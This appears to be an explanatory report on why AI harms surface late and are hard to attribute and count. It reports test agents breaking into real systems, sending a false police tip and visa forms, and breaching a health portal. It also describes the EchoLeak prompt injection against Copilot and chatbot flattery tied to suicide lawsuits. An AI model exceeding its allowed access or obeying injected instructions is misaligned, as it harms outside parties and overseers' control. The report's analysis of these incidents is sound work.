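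The rushed search missed the fourth break-in, which was discovered in August while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The break-in had happened in January, so it had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

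### False tips, visa forms and a health portal

Detection also took up most of the delay in a case involving the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website during a test in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic itself took more than two months to find out. If so, Anthropic told the police less than three weeks after discovering the tip.

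The tip was marked as spam, and Fortune reports that it never reached the police. The spam label saved detectives time, but it also removed a chance to catch the mistake early. A detective who followed up might have found within days that the tip was false, though not necessarily that an AI model had written it.

In other tests, Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications through a US government website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The government had processed none of them when the problem came to light. The dates don't show whether nobody noticed the May application or someone noticed it but did not escalate it effectively enough to prevent the other 19.

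The Australian government waited longer than Hugging Face to hear from OpenAI. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, two to four months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These dates don't show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach and how much came after. The distinction matters for any rule that sets a reporting deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident, because such a rule does not limit how long the company may take to become aware.

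### How long software flaws stay dormant

AI agents have not been widely used for long enough to show how late their slowest failures surface, but software vulnerabilities have a longer history. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the time between a programmer introducing a flaw and someone fixing it in large open-source projects. The average was about four years, ranging from about two in the web browser Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. The lifetimes roughly followed an *exponential* distribution, in which a flaw that has survived for five years is no more likely to be fixed in the next month than a new one.

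Some software flaws stay secret for years after someone finds them. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 vulnerabilities that private researchers had discovered without telling the software's makers. The researchers had also written code to exploit them. On average, 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure, and a quarter of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than nine and a half years.

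Both studies predate AI agents that can find vulnerabilities on their own, and lifetimes may now be getting shorter. Between June 26 and July 13, OpenAI's agents exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in the same file service. A capable agent can find a flaw within days, even one that has long gone unnoticed. The makers can then fix it sooner if the agent reports it, but the harm also comes sooner if the agent exploits it instead.

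The older figures still suggest that early counts may be much too low. Georgia Tech's list of 78 vulnerabilities in AI-written code covers less than a year. If flaws in AI-written code last as long as those in older open-source projects, fewer than a fifth would be found within ten months of being added to a program.

### The known failures are mostly the quick ones

The failures on record at any moment are disproportionately those that surfaced quickly, because one year of observation cannot reveal a failure that takes two years to surface. Statisticians call this *right truncation*, and its effect can be very large in a young technology.

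Suppose that flaws arise at a steady rate over a period T, and that each takes an average time τ to come to light, with delays following the exponential pattern. By the end of the period, the share that people have found is

1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ)).

If τ is four years and T is one year, the share is 11.5%. Those flaws will have surfaced after an average of only 3.8 months, because the slower ones are still hidden. An observer who took the record at face value would conclude that such flaws surface in under four months on average, when the true average is four years. If a second kind of flaw is equally common but takes only a month on average to surface, people will have found 92% of these, and the record will contain eight of them for every slow one.

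The same bias may explain part of why deepfakes seem to be reported faster now. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents from before 2019 often took several years to come to light, while the median delay for incidents after 2021 was one day. Reporting probably did speed up as deepfakes became familiar. But the study's data end in September 2025, so an incident from early 2025 could have a recorded delay of nine months at most, while one from 2017 had eight years to be discovered. A fairer comparison would include only incidents from each period that became public within a year, though it still couldn't measure how many recent cases will take longer.

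Nowcasting does not remove the bias, because it estimates delays from cases that have already surfaced. If no case with a long delay has surfaced yet, the method has no data from which to estimate long delays.

Discovery dates can also make failures seem more concentrated in time than they were. Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta both reported that their own models had broken into real systems, according to Axios. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests, according to Anthropic. This burst of reports came at least partly from companies starting to look, and Anthropic's incidents stretched back to January. A chart of the incidents by discovery date would instead show a sudden outbreak that summer.

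Deliberate searches can find some failures that no victim has noticed. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found no further break-ins of that severity, which is better evidence than an absence of complaints. But the scan covered tests and training environments, and it selected transcripts by signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A similar search would probably miss a chatbot that gradually made its users dependent on it, because those conversations might show no such signs.

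## Why is it hard to trace a harm to an AI system?

Even an obvious harm may be weak evidence against an AI system, because it might have happened without the system. How hard that is to rule out depends largely on the *background rate*, which is how often the harm occurs among people who had no contact with the system.

### Eight patients or 163,000 people

In 1938, doctors began prescribing diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent complications of pregnancy. Four clinical trials in the early 1950s found no evidence that it worked, and its use declined but did not stop. *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011) recounts that in the late 1960s, doctors at one hospital noticed a cluster of girls and young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix, a rare cancer.

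Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston studied eight patients aged 15 to 22 with adenocarcinoma of the vagina. "None of us had heard of it in young people," Herbst recalls in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971) compared the patients' mothers with the mothers of 32 healthy women born at about the same time in the same hospitals. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug DES while pregnant, and none of the other 32 had. If the seven exposures had been distributed at random among the 40 families, the chance of all seven being in patients' families would have been about one in 2.3 million.

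This cancer was a *signature harm*, a harm so rare without its cause that a few cases can point to that cause. It was rare even among the women exposed before birth. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a case report, puts their risk at about 1 in 750.

Now suppose an AI system raises the frequency of a common harm from 1% to 1.1% of its users. That is one extra case per 1,000 people, so the added risk to each person is about the same as with DES. But eight cases would reveal nothing, because most people with the harm would have suffered it anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, researchers would need this many people in each of two groups:

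n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If a harm occurs in 1% of people who don't use the system and 1.1% of those who do, researchers would need about 163,000 people in each group to detect the difference. They would expect about 1,630 cases among the non-users and 1,793 among the users. If the system had 100 million users, it would be harming 100,000 of them.

Some harms have features that strongly suggest an AI system was involved. Before language models existed, lawyers seldom cited judgments that nobody had written. When a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm in 2023 for citing such cases, in *Mata v. Avianca*, there was little doubt that a language model had produced them. A rejected loan, a missed diagnosis or a spell of depression has no comparable feature that would link it to an AI system.

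### What a relative risk implies about one person

Epidemiologists compare groups using the *relative risk* (RR), which is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. A rise from 1% to 1.1% is a relative risk of 1.1. Among 100,000 users, 1,000 would have suffered the harm anyway, and the system adds another 100. If nothing else distinguishes these 1,100 people, the chance that the system caused any one person's harm is 100 in 1,100, or 9%. In general,

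probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR.

The probability of causation exceeds 50% only if the relative risk exceeds 2. American civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 1,100 people would lose if they had only the statistics, including the 100 whom the system harmed. The same formula helps victims of a signature harm, since a relative risk of 100, for example, gives a 99% probability of causation.

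The epidemiologist Sander Greenland (1999), in *Relation of Probability of Causation to Relative Risk and Doubling Dose*, warned courts not to treat this figure as exact. It can be too low if the exposure brings forward a harm that would have happened later. It can also be too low if the exposure protects some people while hurting others, which is plausible for a chatbot. Suppose 100 people would have died by suicide without a chatbot, and the chatbot prevents 20 of those deaths but causes 30 others. The total is then 110 deaths and the relative risk is 1.1, so the formula gives 9%, but the chatbot actually caused 30 of the 110 deaths, or 27%.

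Evidence about the individual can also raise or lower the figure. If someone had none of the usual risk factors, the harm was less likely to happen anyway, and the relative risk for people like them may be well above the average.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, blaming the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, on his long and intimate conversations with its characters. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including the wrongful-death claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). A ruling at that stage means only that the company could be liable if the allegations are true.

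No court decided whether the allegations were true. In January 2026, Nolan reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Character.AI and its co-defendant Google had agreed in principle to settle this suit and several similar ones. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, which normally pauses any lawsuits still pending against a company. The company is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

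The cases against OpenAI are still open. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought 12 California suits together in February. The plaintiffs who asked for this allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to test it properly or warn users. They say its persistent memory, imitation of human empathy, flattery and constant availability made users psychologically dependent on it. Four of their seven suits concern deaths, and the other three concern psychological harm to survivors. Six months later, the judge was still settling which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A separate case over a murder-suicide is proceeding in federal court, where a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it, Courthouse News reported.

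*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits, which state attorneys general filed on October 14 after Florida filed one in June. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed others in the same week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In November, a suit against Google reached federal court. The parents of a 13-year-old girl, who survived, allege that Gemini coached her in planning suicide when she used it on her school laptop, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

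OpenAI has responded to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, by arguing that he was already at risk before he used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. Both points are relevant, but neither rules out that the chatbot contributed. A person already at high risk may also be the most affected by a bad reply, and a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in another.

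Both sides in that case rely on the chat history, which makes the case easier to investigate than most AI harms. The transcript records what ChatGPT wrote and when, but not what the boy would have done if ChatGPT had written something else.

The state attorneys general may be able to avoid that question. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and consumer-protection law generally lets a state sue over misleading claims without proving that the claims injured a particular person. If the states win, the courts may therefore find that OpenAI misled the public without deciding whether ChatGPT caused a death.

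### What population data could add

The number of lawsuits is almost useless as a measure of the danger. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, according to an OpenAI figure cited in the San Francisco petition. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the population and the chatbot had no effect on anyone, about 9,500 of them would still die by suicide in a year, and some would have talked to it about their plans. The estimate by Mengesha and colleagues of millions of badly handled conversations doesn't show how many people were harmed either, because it only counts replies.

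National death statistics would probably not reveal a moderate effect of ChatGPT on suicide. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate by 10% among its users, who are about a fifth of the population, the national total would rise by 2%, or about 1,000 deaths. The total changed by 2% to 5% in each of the four years to 2022, before ChatGPT had many users.

Comparing users with non-users would be more sensitive. By the formula given earlier, detecting a 10% increase in a risk of 14 per 100,000 requires following about 12 million people in each group for a year. ChatGPT has enough users for that. Detecting a doubling of the risk would require only about 170,000 people per group.

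The main obstacle is that people may turn to chatbots because they are already in distress. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on suicide, but 6.6% of its users belong to a group with ten times everyone else's risk of suicide, compared with 5% of non-users. The users would then have a suicide rate about 10% higher than the non-users, and a larger study would only make it look more certain that the chatbot was the cause. Researchers can adjust for a previous diagnosis or hospital stay, but many people at risk have neither.

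A better comparison would use something that changes people's exposure without depending on how they feel. For example, a company might release a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first. Researchers could then compare later signs of crisis in users with and without the safeguard, and perhaps deaths if there were enough users. To compare deaths, they would have to link accounts to death records, which few users would expect a chatbot company to do. The result would also measure the effect of the safeguard rather than the effect of using a chatbot.

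Even an excellent study would only estimate how much a product raises the risk of death across a population, while most of these lawsuits are about whether it caused a particular person's death. If the study found a relative risk of 1.1, regulators would have good reason to believe that the product was killing people, but each family could show only a 9% chance that it caused their relative's death, before considering evidence from the individual case such as the chat transcript.

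### When people take the blame for software

When money is missing from a till, people tend to suspect theft, and when a benefit claim does not match an employer's records, they tend to suspect fraud. Officials accepted these explanations in the first two cases below, but the software was at fault. With the other two systems, nobody could tell from a single case that anything had gone wrong.

| System | Type | In use | Fault established | People affected | Who found it |
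|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, British Post Office | Ordinary accounting software | From 1999 | December 2019 | More than 900 convicted | Sub-postmasters, with help from journalists and forensic accountants |
| MiDAS, Michigan unemployment agency | Ordinary software with fixed rules | From October 2013 | 2015 to 2017 | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud | Claimants and their lawyers, then the state's own review |
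| Health-care risk algorithm | AI, in the broad sense | By 2013 | October 2019 | Total unknown; such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year | Academic researchers |
| Epic sepsis model | AI, in the broad sense | By 2018 | June 2021 | 1,709 cases missed in one hospital's data; total unknown | University of Michigan researchers |

The Horizon software recorded the takings in Post Office branches. When a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the sub-postmaster who ran it usually had to make up the difference, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Many later said the Post Office's helpline had told them that nobody else was having problems. Each saw one unexplained loss, while the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records that might have shown a pattern. From 2000, English courts also presumed that a computer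 was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, which the accused were in no position to obtain.

*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and forensic accountants reported defects in 2013. But the High Court didn't rule that bugs could have caused the shortfalls until 20 years after Horizon's introduction, in a joint lawsuit by 555 people. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

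MiDAS looked for fraud in unemployment claims. One of its methods spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so somebody who had worked for six weeks and then lawfully claimed benefits could appear to have hidden income. MiDAS sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds. Lawyers who represented several claimants could see a pattern that a single claimant could not, and they sued in 2015. The agency later reviewed about 40,000 fully automated findings and reversed 85% of them. It reversed findings less often when staff had played a part, but still overturned 44% of about 22,600.

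The health-care algorithm chose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Among those whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, the Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than the white patients. The algorithm predicted future medical costs about equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy check would have found nothing wrong. But American hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, which made cost a poor measure of need. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Neither the patients who missed out nor their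 doctors could have known any of this.

Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, it missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers are supposed to do, but it overhauled the model the following year. Doctors had little chance of noticing the missed cases one at a time, because there was no alert to question and sepsis kills many patients even when they receive good care.

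### Which company, which version, whose agent?

Investigators often cannot reproduce a current AI system's fault by running it again on the same input, as they could in principle with Horizon or MiDAS. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, its answers can vary because the computer rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, asked a model the same question 1,000 times at the setting meant to remove randomness and got 80 different answers. Changing the software made all 1,000 answers identical, but they took about 60% longer to produce.

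An investigator can run the same input many times and estimate how often the harmful answer appears. This only works with the model version that gave the original answer, and the developer may have withdrawn that version. An agent's surroundings also change. The agent may have acted on a web page that has since been edited, or on the contents of a shopping basket that no longer exists.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need: the prompts and outside material the model read, its written reasoning, its actions, the exact version and settings, and the state of the tools it used. Incident databases that depend on news reports contain almost none of this. Even complete records may not settle the cause, since a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. In April 2025, an update made one of OpenAI's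 models flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had all the records but could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused it.

Responsibility can also be spread across many companies. One develops the model, another builds an application on it, others supply the tools, and an outsider may plant malicious instructions in something the agent reads. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not determine from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults would need different fixes, perhaps by different companies.

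Victims of the drug DES had a similar problem. They could show what had caused their cancer but often not which of roughly 200 manufacturers had made the pills their mothers took decades earlier. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. That was reasonably fair because all the pills contained the same drug. AI models differ in how often they cause harm, so market share would be a poor guide to which model was responsible.

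When an AI agent causes harm, the victim may not know whose system was responsible, as happened at Hugging Face, or even that an AI system was involved, as happened with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### What identifiers and logs would cost

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that governments require more reliable attribution of agents and specify which data developers must preserve. One way to attribute agents is to give each a digital identifier, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems*. The agent would present its identifier to the websites it used. After an incident, a website's owner could give the identifier to the company that issued it, which could then look up the associated account and records.

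Identifiers would help most with agents whose operators are willing to use them. The visa applications and the false tip came from ordinary test runs at Anthropic, an established company, so an identifier might have let the websites' operators trace them within days. An attacker running a downloaded model would leave the identifier off. An agent that had escaped from a test might also lack one, unless the developer's network attached it to all outgoing traffic. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access when they reached Hugging Face, so nobody would have had a reason to register them for it.

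Websites could refuse visitors without an identifier, but they would then need a way to recognise humans, and people might lose the ability to browse anonymously. A permanent identifier would also let websites track an agent's owner across sites. Issuing a different identifier for each site, and revealing the owner only after a serious incident, would reduce that risk, but the issuing company would still hold a list linking people to their agents' actions.

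Identifiers are of little use once the records they refer to have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic by default deleted customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days, but could keep those that violated its policies for up to two years, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt out of storage altogether. Many of the delays described earlier were longer than 30 days. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it could not have searched them for the January break-in.

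Plain text is cheap to store. If a chatbot handles three billion exchanges a day at five kilobytes each, it produces about 5.5 million gigabytes a year. Storing that much would cost around $1.3 million a year at two cents per gigabyte per month. Agent records can be far more expensive to store. An agent that saves a 500-kilobyte screenshot at every step produces a hundred times as much data per step as the chatbot does per exchange.

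Privacy is the stronger objection. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts, and a thief could steal any stored conversation or a court could demand it. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promises to users. The obligation lasted until September. Some of the people who most need help may say nothing if they expect a permanent record.

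Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a limited time by default, and for longer when an agent takes riskier actions, such as making purchases or financial decisions. This makes sense for agents, because their actions can hurt people who never agreed to be involved and have no records of their own. It works less well for conversations about self-harm, where the most useful evidence is also the most private. A company could delete the text of a conversation but keep a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. If a family later produced a copy from the user's phone, a matching fingerprint would show that nobody had altered it. But the company couldn't recover the text from the fingerprint if the user had deleted the copy too.

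## How much of the harm do incident databases record?

After someone has traced a harm to an AI system, researchers usually learn of it from a database that collects news stories. Nobody knows what share of AI harms these databases record, because no database contains the total number of harms. Researchers have instead compared the databases with other evidence in the few areas where it exists.

### Two ways of collecting news

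Mengesha and colleagues found that most contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) come across an article about an incident and send it in, while a few set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to find cases in other languages. Editors then decide whether each submission describes a distinct incident. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 additions to the database from May to July 2026, which brought the incident numbers up to 1618.

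The OECD monitor collects and classifies reports automatically. It uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, to group articles about the same event. A language model then classifies each group as an incident, a hazard or unrelated news. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. By December 5, the OECD website listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined. The newest entry was a police investigation into AI-assisted cheating at a South Korean high school.

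The OECD's list is about 12 times as long as the AIID's, but that ratio overstates the difference in recorded harm. The OECD monitor includes hazards, and it also lets in trend pieces and warnings about dangers that have not hurt anyone. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later can be counted as a second incident. *Whose Risks Count?* screened the OECD's entries for actual harm and merged them with those in the AIID and a third public archive, the AIAAIC Repository. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone.

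### A check against California's collision reports

California's mandatory collision reports for driverless test cars allow an unusually direct test of a news-based database. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's reports with the AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

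The researchers calculated a *Pearson correlation* to see whether the two counts rose and fell together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the counts rise together exactly along a straight line and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.123. Squaring this shows that one count accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which could still be chance.

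The researchers also used each record separately to sort the months into their six phases of harm, such as "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and from how often each phase appeared, the researchers expected 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck the two records achieved:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

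A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The phase test is harsher than it looks. In 46 of the months, the AIID had no autonomous-vehicle incident at all, which put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence". Companies reported at least one collision to California in every month, so the state's record could never match. Those months are good evidence that an empty database does not mean nothing happened, but they also drag the kappa down. If we drop them, and assume that the state's phases were distributed as usual over the remaining months, kappa rises to about 0.15, which is still poor. (The researchers give the length of the comparison as 85 months, although their dates span only 74.)

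Small counts also lower the correlation. Suppose a state logs ten collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of five, and a database records a random 7% of them. The correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.4, even though the sample is fair. With so few months of data, a measured correlation of 0.123 is also compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3.

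A larger problem is that the two sources count different events. California records even minor collisions involving test vehicles. The AIID collects alleged harms that made the news and was not designed to record every minor collision. Its vehicle incidents include Teslas driving under human supervision and an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its software. The comparison shows that the AIID is a poor guide to how many collisions happen in California, but it does not show what share of serious harm the AIID misses.

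News coverage can increase even as the number of incidents falls. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Its collisions in the state's record fell almost to zero, but autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID rose slightly over the following six months. The rise was small enough to be due to chance, though Abraham and colleagues attribute it to press attention.

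### A few cases and millions of conversations

Chatbots have no equivalent of California's collision reports. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for the kind of conversation in their case study, in which a chatbot responded badly to an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AIID had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, and the rest were safety tests and general reports, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

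Against the researchers' own estimate of 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, the databases contain roughly one case for every million. This does not mean that they miss all but a millionth of the harm, because many bad replies hurt nobody, and journalists seldom report a conversation unless someone has died or been badly hurt. The estimate also depends on a chain of assumptions:

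| Step | Figures used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 | The researchers filled in missing months by drawing straight lines |
| American users of all chatbots | 18% of ChatGPT's users, scaled up using its share of web traffic: 34 million, rising to 243 million | Web traffic may not reflect how many people use each chatbot |
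| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 0.15% of users each week | OpenAI published this figure once, in October 2025, and only for ChatGPT |
| Bad replies | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's figures came from "challenging" conversations |

The assumptions about bad replies may matter most. A model that fails in 60% of challenging conversations probably fails less often in ordinary ones, so both totals may be much too high. The estimate could also be too low for some services. It assumes that Character.AI's chatbots fail at the same rate as ChatGPT, although Character.AI offers characters designed to agree with users. The service had about 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers.

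The researchers assumed that 0.15% of users were in distress throughout the two years, so the estimated number of conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled only because the estimated number of users did. If people increasingly turned to chatbots for emotional support during that time, the true increase was larger.

While exposure tripled, the share of conversations that went badly fell to about 0.55 of what it had been, so the number of bad conversations changed by a factor of

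3 × 0.55 ≈ 1.7.

Readers need both the total and the rate, because the total alone would make chatbots seem to be getting more dangerous to each user, and the rate alone would leave out 1.6 million additional bad conversations.

The annual totals also don't show the rise and fall within 2025. On the same assumptions, bad conversations would have peaked at roughly 600,000 in July and fallen to about 130,000 in December, about the same number as in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many American users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

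### The missing denominator

For most AI harms, researchers lack even a rough estimate of exposure. TIME reported that incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and noted that part of the increase reflects growing media coverage. Wider use of AI would also raise the count, even if every system stayed as safe as before.

The OECD divides its incidents by the amount of AI news instead. Its website says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while an OECD presentation hosted by Underline (2026) describes the share as stable. But the amount of AI news measures how much attention AI gets, not how much people use it. If a stock-market boom doubled the number of stories about AI, the share about incidents would halve even if the number of incident stories stayed the same. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has the same limitation.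 It tracks how coverage shifts among 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, which helps show what journalists are writing about but not which dangers are greatest.

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used a substitute, the total number of "stars" that eight popular deepfake tools had received on GitHub, a software site where developers give stars to projects they like. After the researchers adjusted for these stars and for media attention, the rise in deepfake incidents appeared to begin in March 2022, a year before it was visible in the raw counts. However, stars from developers don't measure how often fraudsters use a tool.

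Even with a good denominator, there may be too few incidents to show whether the rate is changing. Companies testing in California drove 23.4 million autonomous miles between December 2020 and November 2024, while the AIID recorded 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate seemed to decline, but if the true rate had been constant, a trend at least that strong would still have appeared by chance 27% of the time. Some of the incidents also involved cars whose miles are not in the California total, so the incident count and the mileage cover different groups of cars.

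### Estimating what no list contains

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of the second batch with tags indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time. In epidemiology, overlapping lists of patients can take the place of the two catches, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains. *National and subnational size estimation of female sex workers in Ghana 2020* gives the basic formula for *capture-recapture* estimation:

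N = MC / R,

where M is the number of cases on the first list, C is the number on the second, R is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose one database lists 60 AI incidents and another lists 40, with 12 in both. The first database contains 12 of the second's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 / 0.30 = 200. The two databases hold 88 different incidents between them, so another 112 would be in neither.

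This works only if incidents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. Two databases that both draw on the news violate that condition. Suppose that 1,000 harms occur and journalists report 100 of them. If one database picks up 60 of the reported harms and the other picks up 40, we would expect 24 to be on both. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the number of harms that made the news and leaves out the other 900.

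Epidemiologists have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors whose diagnoses put patients in one database often report them to the others too, which makes the estimated total too low. The review recommends using at least three lists so that researchers can estimate some of the dependence between them. Even then, *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) showed that standard corrections can be seriously biased when one source refers cases directly to another. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* adds that researchers cannot test the independence assumption directly.

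Overlap between two lists can be meaningless if one has copied the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a dataset of aviation accidents, dropped a planned capture-recapture analysis with two other collections because the dataset already included both, and no statistical correction can remove that dependence. The opposite error happens when researchers fail to recognise the same incident under two titles, which makes the overlap look too small and the estimated total too large. This is a real danger with the OECD's fragmented entries.

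The method can be informative when the data are suitable. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimated that the International Organization for Migration's records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents on that route and 62% to 81% of the deaths. Sources tend to report some of the same incidents, such as the most severe ones. The researchers modelled this tendency but warn that some dependence between sources may remain.

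For AI, the best second list would come from sources that do not rely on the news, such as insurers, hospitals or companies' complaints departments. Even then, neither list would include a harm that nobody recognised as involving AI.

### Why company filings do not fill the gap

Company filings seem to be a poor independent record of AI harm, even though companies listed in the United States must tell investors about important risks. *Whose Risks Count?* compares 1,901 incidents from the databases with what the companies involved had filed before and after each one. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or afterwards. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

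The gap depends on the kind of harm. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as inaccurate answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to independent news outlets. An omission may be legal, because companies only have to disclose what matters to investors, and a harm to the public may cost the company nothing.

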